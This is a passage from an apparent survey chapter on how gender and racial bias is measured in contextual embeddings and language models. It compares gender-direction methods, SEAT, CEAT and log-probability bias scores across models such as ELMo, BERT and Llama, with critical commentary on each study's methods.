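Besides looking at the components, Basta and colleagues applied four tests that earlier researchers had used on word2vec. They ran each of the last three tests ten times, using a different random sentence for each word each time.

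| Test | ELMo, average | ELMo, range | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias of professions | 0.03 | – | 0.08 |
| Clustering by gender lean | 70.1% | 69.1–71.3% | 99.9% |
| Classification by gender lean | 85.56% | 83.33–88.43% | 98.25% |
| Gender of professions' neighbours (correlation) | 0.89 | 0.801–0.961 | 0.774 |

Gonen and Goldberg measured the last word2vec figure and reported it as 0.747, so 0.774 probably has two digits swapped. ELMo looks less biased than word2vec on three of the tests and more biased on the neighbour test.

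For direct bias, Basta and colleagues left out sentences that also contained a definitional word such as *she*, so that a nearby pronoun wouldn't affect the professions' scores. The score drops from 0.08 in word2vec to 0.03 in ELMo, partly because the chance level is lower in ELMo's 1,024 dimensions. The score is about 1.7 times chance in word2vec and 1.2 times in ELMo. A component that all of ELMo's vectors share could lower the score further without removing any gender information.

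Clustering accuracy probably fell so far because each ELMo vector came from one random sentence, and k-means may group the words by differences between the sentences instead of by gender. A trained classifier can ignore those differences, and its accuracy fell much less, to slightly below the 88.88% that Gonen and Goldberg's classifier reached on hard-debiased word2vec. Both tests also favour word2vec because their word lists contain the words that lean most strongly male or female in word2vec, which may not be the most extreme words in ELMo.

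The higher correlation in ELMo on the neighbour test may come from a change in method. Gonen and Goldberg looked for each profession's neighbours among words in general, whereas Basta and colleagues looked only among other professions. The narrower search excludes words such as *hospital*, which is close to *nurse* because of subject matter, so gender can have more influence on which words are closest.

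Direct bias and clustering give high scores only if gender is prominent in the vectors, while classification and the neighbour test can detect it even when it is a minor part. The results suggest that gender accounts for less of the difference between contextual vectors than between word2vec vectors, but is still easy to recover. Basta and colleagues recommend emphasising classification and neighbours when testing a debiasing method, since a method could score well on the other measures without removing the gender information.

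### A direction for each layer of BERT

Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, looked for a gender direction at every layer of BERT base, which has twelve layers and 768 numbers per vector. They wrote one sentence with eleven female words among neutral ones, and a copy with the male counterparts, rather than sampling sentences. The pairs were nine of the original ten plus *queen*/*king* and *aunt*/*uncle*. They hoped that using so many words of one gender would make the gender clear from context.

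They subtracted the two sentences' vectors at every position, including those of neutral words. At the input layer, a neutral word has the same vector in both sentences, so only the gendered words contribute. In later layers, the surrounding words affect the neutral words' vectors, so these differ too. The components therefore combine the differences between gendered words, which Basta and colleagues used, with the effect of gender on other words, which Zhao and colleagues used. Because all the differences come from one pair of sentences, they may also reflect peculiarities of that pair.

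To test a direction, Bhardwaj and colleagues projected words onto it and chose the cut-off that best separated 222 male words from their female counterparts. They then applied the cut-off to 595 male and 404 female words from another list. The first component separated these words well at every layer, and the second component did about as well in the middle layers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the second component nevertheless holds hardly any gender information beyond what the input layer already had. They compared directions across BERT's layers, which is meaningful because each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. The input layer's first component had a high cosine similarity with the first component of the later layers, and in the middle layers the second component also became similar to it.

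This is a weak reason to drop it. The components of a single layer are perpendicular, so if both resemble the input layer's gender direction, each contains a different part of it. If their cosines with that direction are 0.7 and 0.6, the first component accounts for 0.7² = 49% of its squared length, and the two together account for 85%.

Their algorithm instead finds the direction at the input layer, subtracts it from every vector, and passes the edited vectors to the next layer. There it finds a new direction from the remaining gender difference, subtracts that too, and continues to layer 12. The directions found this way are much less similar to the input layer's direction. So after the algorithm removes a direction at one layer, later layers still produce a difference between the male and female sentences along other directions.

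The directions contain much of the gender information. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained small neural networks to distinguish male from female words using BERT's vectors. Removing the directions made the networks less accurate, and with vectors from the deeper layers they did worse than a simple classifier that did not use BERT.

They also used these networks, which could only label words male or female, to classify neutral words such as *owner*, *bidder* and *genius*. Using vectors from the last layer, the network labelled 85.4% of these words male. Removing the directions reduced this to 71.9%.

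### When the sentence contradicts the stereotype

A gender direction in a contextual model should be sensitive to context, so *plumber* should be further towards the female side in "she is a plumber" than in "he is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this in Dutch, where many profession words have an unmarked form, used for everyone, and a female form with a suffix. For example, *verpleger* means "nurse" and *verpleegster* means "female nurse".

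The researchers trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, which let them save copies of it during training. The books contain about 26 million words, less than a hundredth of the 3.3 billion in the original BERT's training text. To find the gender direction, they collected the last-layer vectors of gendered Dutch words in up to 200 contexts each and trained a linear support vector machine to separate male from female words. The gender direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. They left out *zij*, which means both "she" and "they", and *haar*, which means both "her" and "hair".

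The classifier was tested on words it had not seen in training, to check that it had not merely memorised its training words. Its accuracy rose from about 50% at the start of BERT's training to just above 92% after 20 passes through the corpus, then levelled off. The best single coordinate, number 211 of 768, gave about 77% accuracy on its own, but leaving it out barely changed the full classifier's accuracy.

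Klein and colleagues take this as evidence that gender does not lie along a single direction. However, the test concerns individual coordinates, and a single direction can be spread across all 768 of them. Removing one coordinate would then have little effect.

The main experiment used 5,148 sentences containing professions, such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). A profession counted as stereotypically female if women held more than half of its jobs in Dutch labour statistics for 2024. The test was whether the profession word's vector, projected onto the gender direction, fell on the side matching the gender of the sentence's subject. It did in 82.5% of sentences that fit the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it.

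The breakdown by subject shows more clearly that the subject made little difference. The table restates the reported accuracies as the share of profession words that fell on the male side.

| Profession word | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked form, mostly male profession | 93% | 91% |
| Unmarked form, mostly female profession | 40% | 40% |
| Female suffix, mostly male profession | – | 17% |
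| Female suffix, mostly female profession | – | 3% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman had almost no effect on unmarked words. When the subject was a woman in a mostly male profession, only 9% of unmarked words fell on the female side, although the sentence made her gender clear. The suffix had a strong effect, but Klein and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute it to the word ending alone, since the gender direction reflects both word endings and stereotypes. The direction comes from pairs such as *koning* and *koningin* ("king" and "queen"), in which the female word often has a suffix too.

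The experiment records only which side of zero a word falls on, so a subject could move the vector some distance without changing the result. The scores also omit the constant term in the classifier's formula, so zero is not exactly where the classifier divides male from female. This could raise or lower every percentage in the table.

The choice of direction may matter even more. Klein and colleagues derived theirs from words such as *king* and *queen*, then used it to look for the subject's gender in profession words. BERT might store a word's own gender along one direction and the gender of the person it refers to along another. Zhao and colleagues trained their classifier on the occupation words and predicted the pronoun's gender from ELMo with about 88% accuracy. The Dutch results show that the subject's gender is largely missing from Klein's direction, but without a similar test on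 the Dutch model, they don't rule out that it is present elsewhere in the vector.

### Separating grammatical gender from social gender

Nouns for things have a grammatical gender in Spanish and French, as in the Spanish *luna* ("moon"), which is feminine, and *sol* ("sun"), which is masculine. A direction derived from pairs such as *actor* and *actriz* may therefore combine grammar with associations about men and women. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) tried to isolate the grammatical part using about 6,000 nouns for things in each language, half masculine and half feminine.

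They compared sentences from Wikipedia with sentences from ten neutral templates that merely mention or describe the noun. They took last-layer vectors from BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R for both, giving six combinations of language and model. They also compared three ways of finding the direction: subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one, training a linear support vector machine, and using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the groups relative to their spread.

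A good grammatical direction should account for the gender difference between nouns for things but not for the one between *actor* and *actriz*. Xiao and Li therefore removed each direction and measured how far the gap between masculine and feminine words had shrunk. They used one score for nouns and another for 100 pairs of occupation words:

noun reduction = 1 − (gap after removal / gap before)

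occupation preservation = gap after removal / gap before

Both scores should be close to 1. The paper gives two definitions of the gap, and the reported scores fit only the one that uses a separate direction for social gender. The other uses the direction just removed, which would make every gap zero.

| Method | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
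| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that grammatical gender is a shift between two groups of words rather than a boundary between them. But the noun score favours the difference of averages almost by construction, because subtracting that direction makes the two groups' averages equal and so removes the gap between them by any measure. The remaining error comes mainly from testing on nouns that were not used to find the direction.

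They also conclude that templates consistently give a cleaner direction than natural text. With the difference of averages, templates did give a higher noun score in all six combinations, but only by 0.007 to 0.016. On the harmonic mean, their main measure, templates scored higher in three combinations and Wikipedia in the other three. Giving less weight to nouns with strong social associations brought no consistent improvement. For this purpose, the choice of sentences mattered much less than the choice of method.

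The occupation scores are better evidence of how many gender directions there are. Removing the template-based direction left 76% to 92% of the gap between male and female occupation words. Grammatical and social gender therefore overlap in these models but have different directions. A study that finds one gender direction from Spanish or French word pairs would measure a mixture of the two.

### Large language models

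An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied the recipe to four openly available language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used nine of the original ten definitional pairs, dropping *Mary* and *John* because they planned to test the direction on first names.

For each word, they took 3,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and swapped the word for its counterpart, which gave 6,000 contexts per pair. They averaged each word's vectors over these contexts, centred each pair and applied principal component analysis. They do not say which layer the vectors came from.

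The first component explained between 32% and 42% of the variance, depending on the model. Nine pairs can produce at most nine components, so an even split would give each about 11%. For random word pairs in Llama, the variance explained fell more gradually from one component to the next. The first component explained less variance than in word2vec, where it explained 60.5% in the Responsibly library's run, even though averaging over thousands of sentences should have removed most of the variation between contexts. In Mistral, the first two components together seemed to describe gender better than the first alone.

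To check that the first component represents gender, An and colleagues used 470 American first names, ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female. They inserted each name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged the name's vectors across those sentences. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on 70% of the names to predict whether most people with a name are women, using either the whole vector or only its position along a single direction. The table gives the accuracy on the remaining names, averaged over five random splits.

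| Model | Whole vector | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

In all four models, the first component predicts the gender of names far more accurately than always answering "female", which would be right for about 54% of them. The component was computed from words such as *she* and *daughter*, without any names, so this is good evidence that the direction generalises beyond the words that define it.

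These accuracies are weaker evidence that the direction contains all the gender information in the vector. In OLMo and Phi, the first component predicted gender better than the whole vector did, even though a number computed from a vector cannot contain more information than the vector. This probably happened because a classifier with thousands of inputs and only about 330 training names fits accidental patterns. Whole-vector accuracy therefore underestimates the gender information in the vector, and the nearly equal accuracies in Llama do not mean that the first component captures all of it.

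*It's How You Ask* (2026) also reports fairly weak information about the gender of names in a related model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Linear classifiers at each layer predicted whether the name at the end of a message was male or female. Their score peaked at 0.717 at layer 5 and was between 0.61 and 0.68 at most layers. The classifiers used the average vector of the whole message, to which the name contributes only a little, so the name's own vector may contain more information about gender.

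### How an occupation changes a name's gender

An and colleagues next tested whether an occupation moves a name's vector along the gender direction. They gave the models text of the form "{NAME} is a {OCCUPATION}. Is {NAME} male or female?" and recorded the vector at each occurrence of the name. These models process text from left to right, so the occupation can affect only the second occurrence. The test used 28 occupations, with the word *person* as a neutral comparison.

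In all four models, occupations held mostly by women moved names towards the female side, and occupations held mostly by men moved them towards the male side. For example, *nurse* (90.9% of its biographies in the data were of women) made names more female, while *comedian* (21.1%) made them more male. The models' probability of answering "female" changed in the same way. Names common to both sexes moved more than clearly male or female names, except in OLMo.

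Context therefore affects the position along the direction in these models, whereas it hardly changed which side words fell on in the Dutch BERT. Three differences between the experiments could explain this. An and colleagues measured how far a name moved, while Klein and colleagues recorded only which side of zero a profession fell on. An ambiguous name also starts near the middle, where a small shift has more effect than it would on a word that leans strongly to one side. Finally, the large models were trained on far more text.

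### From name vectors to occupation predictions

In their last experiment, An and colleagues related the gender direction to the models' output. They took 270 biographies for each of the 28 occupations, half about women and half about men, with names and gendered pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the model for the person's occupation, which required 3,553,200 prompts per model.

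Because every name appears in the same biographies, any difference in Llama's output between names must come from the name. For one dietitian's biography, the output was "personal trainer" for Duc, Hunter and Dakota and "dietitian" for Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie.

Each occupation has two correlation coefficients. The bias coefficient is the correlation between the percentage of people with a given name who are women and how often the model correctly predicts the occupation for that name. In Llama, it was 0.68 for dietitians, who are mostly women, and −0.55 for pastors, who are mostly men. The internal coefficient is the correlation between a name's position along the gender direction and the probability the model assigns to the correct occupation. If the direction reveals biased behaviour, occupations with a high bias coefficient should also have a high internal coefficient.

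Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi. The direction was thus a useful guide to which predictions depended on gender, but it failed for some occupations. The internal coefficient did not show the bias in the predictions for *nurse* and *journalist*, and it showed a bias for *physician* and *accountant* that the predictions did not have.

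The direction's accuracy in predicting a name's gender did not reliably indicate how well it predicted bias. Mistral had the lowest accuracy on names using the first component, at 67.8%, but a higher correlation with biased predictions than Llama. The bias coefficient can also be high when the effect is small, because it is a correlation and measures how consistently accuracy changes with the gender of the name, rather than by how much.

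These correlations do not show that the models use the gender direction when they predict an occupation. A name's position along the direction correlates with the percentage of people with that name who are women, so a similar pattern would appear if names affected predictions in some other way. *It's How You Ask* reports that the gender of the name at the end of a message had no effect on the output of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, even though the model's vectors contained some information about the name's gender.

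## Do association tests agree when applied to contextual models?

The WEAT found in GloVe every human association that Caliskan and colleagues looked for. Between 2019 and 2021, four teams adapted the test to contextual models. They made different choices about which sentences to put the test words in and what to compare:

| Method | Sentences | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT | Short templates, such as "This is Adam." | Cosines between whole-sentence vectors |
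| Word-level SEAT | The same templates | Cosines between the test words' own vectors |
| Log-probability bias score | Templates with a blank to fill | The probabilities the model gives to the missing word |
| CEAT | Reddit comments | Cosines between word vectors, over many samples of sentences |

Each method produces an effect size d, as the WEAT does. If the methods measure the same bias, they should give similar scores for the same word lists in the same model.

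### Whole-sentence vectors

May and colleagues introduced SEAT, which places each test word in several sentence templates that carry little meaning of their own. The name *Adam*, for example, appears in eight sentences, including "Adam is there." and "The person's name is Adam." The model turns each sentence into one vector, and SEAT applies the WEAT formulas to these sentence vectors instead of word vectors.

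They added two tests to the ones from Caliskan and colleagues. One compares Black and white women's names with adjectives from the "angry Black woman" stereotype, such as *loud* and *hostile*, and with their opposites. The other concerns a double bind that psychologists observed in 2004. People found women who clearly succeeded in a typically male job less likable than equally successful men, and judged women less competent when their success was unclear.

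The table shows how many of the 14 test versions highlighted in the paper were significant. The last column is corrected for the number of tests, since some will reach p < 0.01 by chance.

| Model | p < 0.01 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 12 | 7 |
| InferSent | 11 | 6 |
| GenSen | 11 | 8 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 5 | 3 |
| ELMo | 2 | 1 |
| GPT | 2 | 1 |
| BERT (large) | 2 | 1 |

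In ELMo, GPT and BERT, the only association that remained significant after the correction was not a social bias: flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were. The sentence-level test of whether male names are associated with career words and female names with family words gave an effect size of 1.74 with averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 with BERT.

May and colleagues argue against concluding that the newer models are less biased, even though they appear so in the test results, because developers had trained these models on ordinary text without controlling for bias. They also caution against treating the number of significant results, or their average size, as an absolute measure of bias.

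Some of the results were implausible. The mathematics/arts and science/arts tests use lists of the same size and concern much the same stereotype, so their p-values should be similar. With averaged GloVe vectors, both were 10⁻⁵, but with BERT they were 10⁻⁵ for mathematics/arts and 0.14 for science/arts, and with GPT they were 0.89 and 10⁻⁴. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity in these models.

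ELMo's results looked even stranger. Three tests compare European American and African American names using progressively shorter lists. ELMo's p-values were 1, 0.97 and 10⁻⁴, although they should have risen as the tests lost statistical power. SEAT's significance test is one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means the association runs strongly in the opposite direction. ELMo thus seemed to favour African American names on one list and European American names on another.

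ELMo's apparent lack of gender bias was mostly due to a programming error. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) re-ran the four methods and found that the original SEAT code gave ELMo each sentence as a string of characters instead of a list of words, so ELMo computed vectors for single letters. Fixing the error changed the career/family effect from −0.38 to 1.38 and the flowers/insects effect from 0.42 to 1.18. The error did not affect BERT or GPT, so their inconsistent p-values need another explanation.

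Another weakness of SEAT's p-values is that the significance test shuffles sentences, not names, so it counts the eight sentences about Adam as eight separate observations. A test with eight names on each side becomes one with 64 sentences on each side, although it contains no more information about names in general. This may be why the template versions produced more significant results than the single-word versions, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller.

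### The test word's own vector

A vector for "This is Adam." reflects the whole sentence, which could obscure the model's associations with *Adam*. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the sentence templates but compared the vectors of the test words. The paper tested ELMo, GPT, two sizes of BERT and two sizes of GPT-2, and added tests for race and for intersecting groups, such as Black women.

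The choice of vector often changed the result completely. These are some of the largest differences:

| Test | Model | Sentence vector (d) | Word vector (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male / female names, career / family | BERT base | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics / arts, male / female terms | BERT base | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| European / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | GPT-2 (345M) | −0.30 | 1.22 |
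| White men's / Black women's names, pleasant / unpleasant | GPT | −0.06 | 1.26 |
| White / Black women's names, "angry Black woman" | GPT | −0.82 | 1.04 |
| Male / female names, stereotyped occupations | GPT | 1.74 | 0.10 |
| White men's / Black women's names, pleasant / unpleasant | BERT large | 1.68 | 0.26 |

The first five rows show associations that SEAT missed. In the last two, the sentence vector gave a large effect and the word vector a small one. Across all tests and contextual models, Tan and Celis counted 93 cases in which at least one of the two vectors gave a significant result: only the word vector in 34, only the sentence vector in 24, and both in 35. They recommend using both vectors, which would catch more biases but also give each test two chances to produce a false positive.

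They also observe that none of the negative effect sizes, which would indicate associations contrary to the stereotype, was significant. But the test is one-sided, so a negative effect could not have been significant. One of GPT's scores on the likability test was −1.57 with eight names on each side, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Some models may therefore have strong associations against the stereotype that a count of significant results leaves out.

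In BERT base, 58% of the race tests were significant, compared with 32% of the gender tests. In BERT large, the figures were 58% and 12%. Tan and Celis take this as a sign that racial bias is the more severe problem in these models. However, the main race test has 32 names on each side and the career/family test has eight, so a smaller effect can reach significance on the race test, and the proportions cannot show which bias is larger.

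Their comparison of intersecting groups is more informative because it uses effect sizes. They measured how much more strongly white men's names were associated with pleasantness than Black women's names were, then compared this gap with the gaps between white and Black men and between white men and white women. Where the first gap was significant, it was larger than the other two in every case except BERT base's word vectors.

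Tan and Celis built on the original SEAT code, so their ELMo scores contain the same error. Only 8% of their ELMo tests were significant, which they attributed to how ELMo builds vectors for unfamiliar names from their letters. In the corrected run by Husse and Spitz, the association between gendered names and stereotyped occupations rose from −0.27 to 1.21.

### Word probabilities instead of cosines

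If cosine similarity is the problem, one can avoid vectors altogether. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, instead used BERT's predictions of hidden words to measure how an attribute such as *programmer* changes the probabilities of *he* and *she*. They used this procedure:

1. Give BERT the sentence "BLANK is a programmer" and record the probability of *he* in the blank.
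2. Give it "BLANK is a BLANK" and record the probability of *he* in the first blank. This is the prior, which indicates how likely *he* is when the attribute is unknown.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Do the same for *she* and subtract the result from the result for *he*.

As a formula, the log-probability bias score for *programmer* is

log( p(he | programmer) / p(he) ) − log( p(she | programmer) / p(she) )

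Suppose BERT gives *he* a probability of 0.6 before "is a programmer" and 0.4 in the sentence with two blanks, and gives *she* 0.1 and 0.2. The score is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.1/0.2) = 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10. Without the priors, it would be log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. The difference of 0.69 is log(0.4/0.2), because in this example BERT gives *he* twice the probability of *she* when the occupation is also blank.

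Kurita and colleagues calculated an effect size by averaging the scores for each attribute word and comparing the two attribute lists, such as career and family words. The table compares their results with those from the WEAT.

| Test | GloVe, cosine | BERT, cosine | BERT, log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.54 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| European / African American, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
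| Male / female, career / family | 1.81 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Male / female, mathematics / arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Male / female, science / arts | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

All five log-probability scores were significant at the 0.01 level, but none of BERT's cosine scores was. Kurita and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes these biases and that their log-probability method is more sensitive to them than cosine similarity is.

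The effect sizes support this clearly only for career and family, where the log-probability score is more than twice the cosine score. For race, the cosine score is larger but was not significant. This may be because the cosine test had few names to shuffle, since only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. The log-probability test instead shuffled the attribute words, and the full pleasant and unpleasant lists have 25 words each.

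The two methods also used different target words. For the log-probability score, Kurita and colleagues replaced the names with simpler terms, such as *he*, *women*, *black* and *white*, because many of the original words produced ungrammatical sentences with very low probabilities. For flowers and insects, they used only *flower*, *flowers*, *insect* and *insects*.

Simplifying the word lists changes the results a great deal. When Husse and Spitz used the full lists of 25 flowers and 25 insects, the log-probability score was only 0.09. The association between flowers and pleasantness is not in doubt, and the cosine methods found it in BERT, so the score seems to fail with rare words such as *azalea* and *gladiola*. For career and family, the full list of names gave 1.00, while the simplified list gave 0.54, about half of what Kurita's team had reported.

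It is also unclear whether a score of zero is neutral. Using *he* and *she*, Kurita and colleagues found that 88.5% of entries from a list of well-paid public-sector jobs leaned male, as did 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Dividing by the prior should have removed BERT's general preference for *he*, but positive and negative traits leaned male about equally often, so the sentence with two blanks may be a poor baseline. Comparisons between two attribute lists are safer, because a shift that affects both lists equally cancels out.

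The method needs a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so Husse and Spitz could apply it only to BERT. They note that extending it to models that predict the next word is not straightforward.

### Many natural sentences per word

Templates are unlike most of the text a model processes, and a handful of them may give an unrepresentative score. In 2021, Guo and Caliskan introduced CEAT, which uses the varied contexts of real text. According to Husse and Spitz, researchers collect up to 10,000 Reddit comments from 2014 for each word in the test. They then pick one comment per word at random, take the words' vectors from those comments, and compute a WEAT effect size. Repeating this 10,000 times with new comments gives a distribution of effect sizes instead of a single value.

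A random-effects model, a standard tool for pooling the results of separate studies, combines them into a weighted mean:

combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size of sample i, and vᵢ is its weight, which is one divided by the sum of two variances. These are the variance within the sample, which comes from having few words, and the variance between samples, which comes from using different sentences.

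The table gives Guo and Caliskan's combined effect sizes, followed by the scores that Husse and Spitz obtained when they repeated the tests.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35, 1.32 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.21, 0.10 |
| European / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.31, 0.20 | 0.09, 0.25 |
| Male / female names, career / family | 1.31, 1.43 | 0.41, 0.35 | 0.34, 0.03 |
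| Mental / physical illness, temporary / permanent | 1.01, 1.04 | 0.40, 0.02 | −0.21, −0.06 |
| White men's / Black women's names, stereotyped traits | 1.25, 1.03 | 0.98, 0.54 | −0.19, 0.48 |

The career/family association is nearly as strong in ELMo as in GloVe (1.81), weaker in BERT, and weaker still in GPT-2.

With 10,000 samples, even a tiny mean effect size is statistically significant. Suppose the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of their mean is then about 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, so a mean of 0.02 is four standard errors from zero and highly significant. Yet about 48% of the samples would show an association in the opposite direction. Husse and Spitz found a significant mean of 0.02 for mental and physical illness in BERT. Their only non-significant CEAT scores were for gender bias in BLOOM, a 2022 language model.

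A CEAT result should be reported with the spread of effect sizes as well as the mean, because a mean of 0.3 could come from a mild association in nearly every context or from a strong one in some contexts and a reversed one in others. Husse and Spitz tabulate only the means. CEAT also samples different sentences for a fixed set of words. All 10,000 samples of the career/family test use the same sixteen names, so a very small p-value does not show that other names would give the same result.

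Husse and Spitz call the differences between their scores and the original ones marginal and attribute most of them to random sampling. That explanation fits the ELMo scores, but the drops from 0.40 to 0.02 in BERT and from 0.34 to 0.03 in GPT-2 are far larger than random sampling should produce. They suggest that the sign changed in GPT-2's last row because their word lists kept compound terms such as *fried-chicken*, which the original study had shortened to *chicken*.

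Scores may also depend on how one handles words that the model splits into pieces. Husse and Spitz averaged the vectors of the pieces and concluded that the choice of method makes no difference, but their detailed results suggest that it does for some tests. BERT's score for mental and physical illness was −0.23 using the first piece of each word and 0.32 using the last. GPT-2's score on the test of white men's and Black women's names was 1.17 using the first piece and zero using the last. The career/family scores hardly changed, probably because common first names and words such as *salary* are seldom split.

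### How far the four methods agree

Husse and Spitz ran eight bias tests with each method wherever possible. Besides the three models from the original studies, they used the smallest versions of OPT and BLOOM, two language models released in 2022. Their career/family scores, using male and female names, can be compared directly:

| Method | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
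| SEAT | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Word-level SEAT | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| CEAT | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Log-probability bias score | – | 1.00 | – | – | – |

On this test, the methods all show a strong association in ELMo and an almost undetectable one in GPT-2 and BLOOM. For BERT and OPT, the score depends on the method, and CEAT gives the lowest value for both.

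Husse and Spitz compared the methods by correlating their scores across all eight tests. A high correlation means that two methods rank the biases in a model similarly, even if one gives larger values.

| Methods compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT and word-level SEAT | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SEAT and CEAT | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
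| Word-level SEAT and CEAT | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The log-probability score, available only for BERT, had correlations between −0.14 and 0.23 with the three cosine methods.

With only eight tests, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Few correlations outside ELMo reach that threshold, so most of the table is too uncertain to show either agreement or disagreement. A correlation can also depend heavily on one or two tests. BERT's correlation between SEAT and word-level SEAT is −0.44, but it would be about 0.43 without the two tests that compare white men with Black women.

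Husse and Spitz conclude that small design decisions can change the scores substantially, but that correcting errors makes the published results more alike. The second conclusion holds well for ELMo but is harder to see in BERT, where even repeated runs of the same method disagree. For career and family in BERT base, SEAT gave −0.34 in the original study, −0.74 when Tan and Celis ran it and 1.05 when Husse and Spitz did. Husse and Spitz attribute such differences to a cleaned set of templates and variations in the model. If changes this small can reverse the result of one method, different methods are unlikely to agree.

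The choice of context also affects the scores, and the direction of the effect can differ by model. Replacing Reddit comments with templates in CEAT lowered ELMo's career/family score from 1.43 to 0.68 but raised OPT's from 0.26 to 0.84. Husse and Spitz found no context that was best for every bias. They recommend word vectors over sentence vectors; the sentence vectors gave fewer significant results and smaller effects overall.

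Some of the instability was already present in static embeddings. Replacing names such as *John* and *Amy* with terms such as *man* and *woman* lowered ELMo's career/family score under CEAT from 1.43 to 0.32. The same replacement lowered GloVe's score from 1.81 to 0.55 in the study by Tan and Celis. We can therefore infer little about group terms in BERT from a low score for names, and vice versa.

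### The WEAT on current embedding models

Researchers still use the original WEAT on newer models, such as Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). These models turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, which usually compare texts by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is therefore a more natural measure for them than for BERT's classification marker.

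Kitahara and Yamaguchi used 40 artificial job advertisements as targets instead of words, and the eight male and eight female terms from Caliskan and colleagues as attributes. Half the advertisements used "agentic" language, such as *competitive* and *decisive*, and half used "communal" language, such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. They tested the job titles and the full descriptions separately in each model. In all four combinations of model and text, the agentic advertisements were more strongly associated with male terms than the communal ones were, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

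These are large effects, similar to those for mathematics, science and the arts in GloVe. However, the advertisements differed in occupation as well as style. The agentic titles included *Regional Director* and the communal ones included *Patient Care Coordinator*, so the scores may reflect stereotypes about occupations as much as the gender associations of words like *competitive*. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also infer that the communal advertisements are closer to female terms than to male ones. This does not follow from a positive d, because both groups could be closer to male terms, the agentic one more so.

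One study used the WEAT to support an experiment with six chat models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Acting as recruiters, the models rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10. For female candidates, the average rating was 6.72 for agentic advertisements and 7.53 for communal ones. For male candidates, the averages were 6.85 and 7.11, and the difference between them was not significant.

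Kitahara and Yamaguchi caution that the embedding models are not the chat models they tested, so the WEAT results are only indirect evidence about why the chat models behaved as they did. The two experiments' results also do not match well. The style of the advertisement significantly affected the chat models' ratings when they were given only the descriptions, but not when they were given only the job titles. In Gemma-embedding, however, the WEAT effect was larger for titles (1.42) than for descriptions (1.01).

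## How does the geometry of contextual vectors affect bias scores?

Most association tests compare words by cosine similarity, which depends on every part of their vectors, including parts unrelated to gender. If all of a model's vectors share a large component, any two words have high cosine similarity and a difference in gender barely changes it, though a classifier could still detect that difference easily.

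### A shared offset

In the earlier two-dimensional example, *he* was (0.6, 0.8), *she* was (−0.6, 0.8) and *engineer* was (0.28, 0.96). Now give each vector a third coordinate of 10, so that *engineer* becomes (0.28, 0.96, 10). Every vector's length rises from 1 to √101, or about 10.05. The new coordinate cancels in *he* minus *she*, so the gender direction g stays horizontal and *engineer* has the same component along it as before. The scores nevertheless change:

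| Quantity | Without the offset | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
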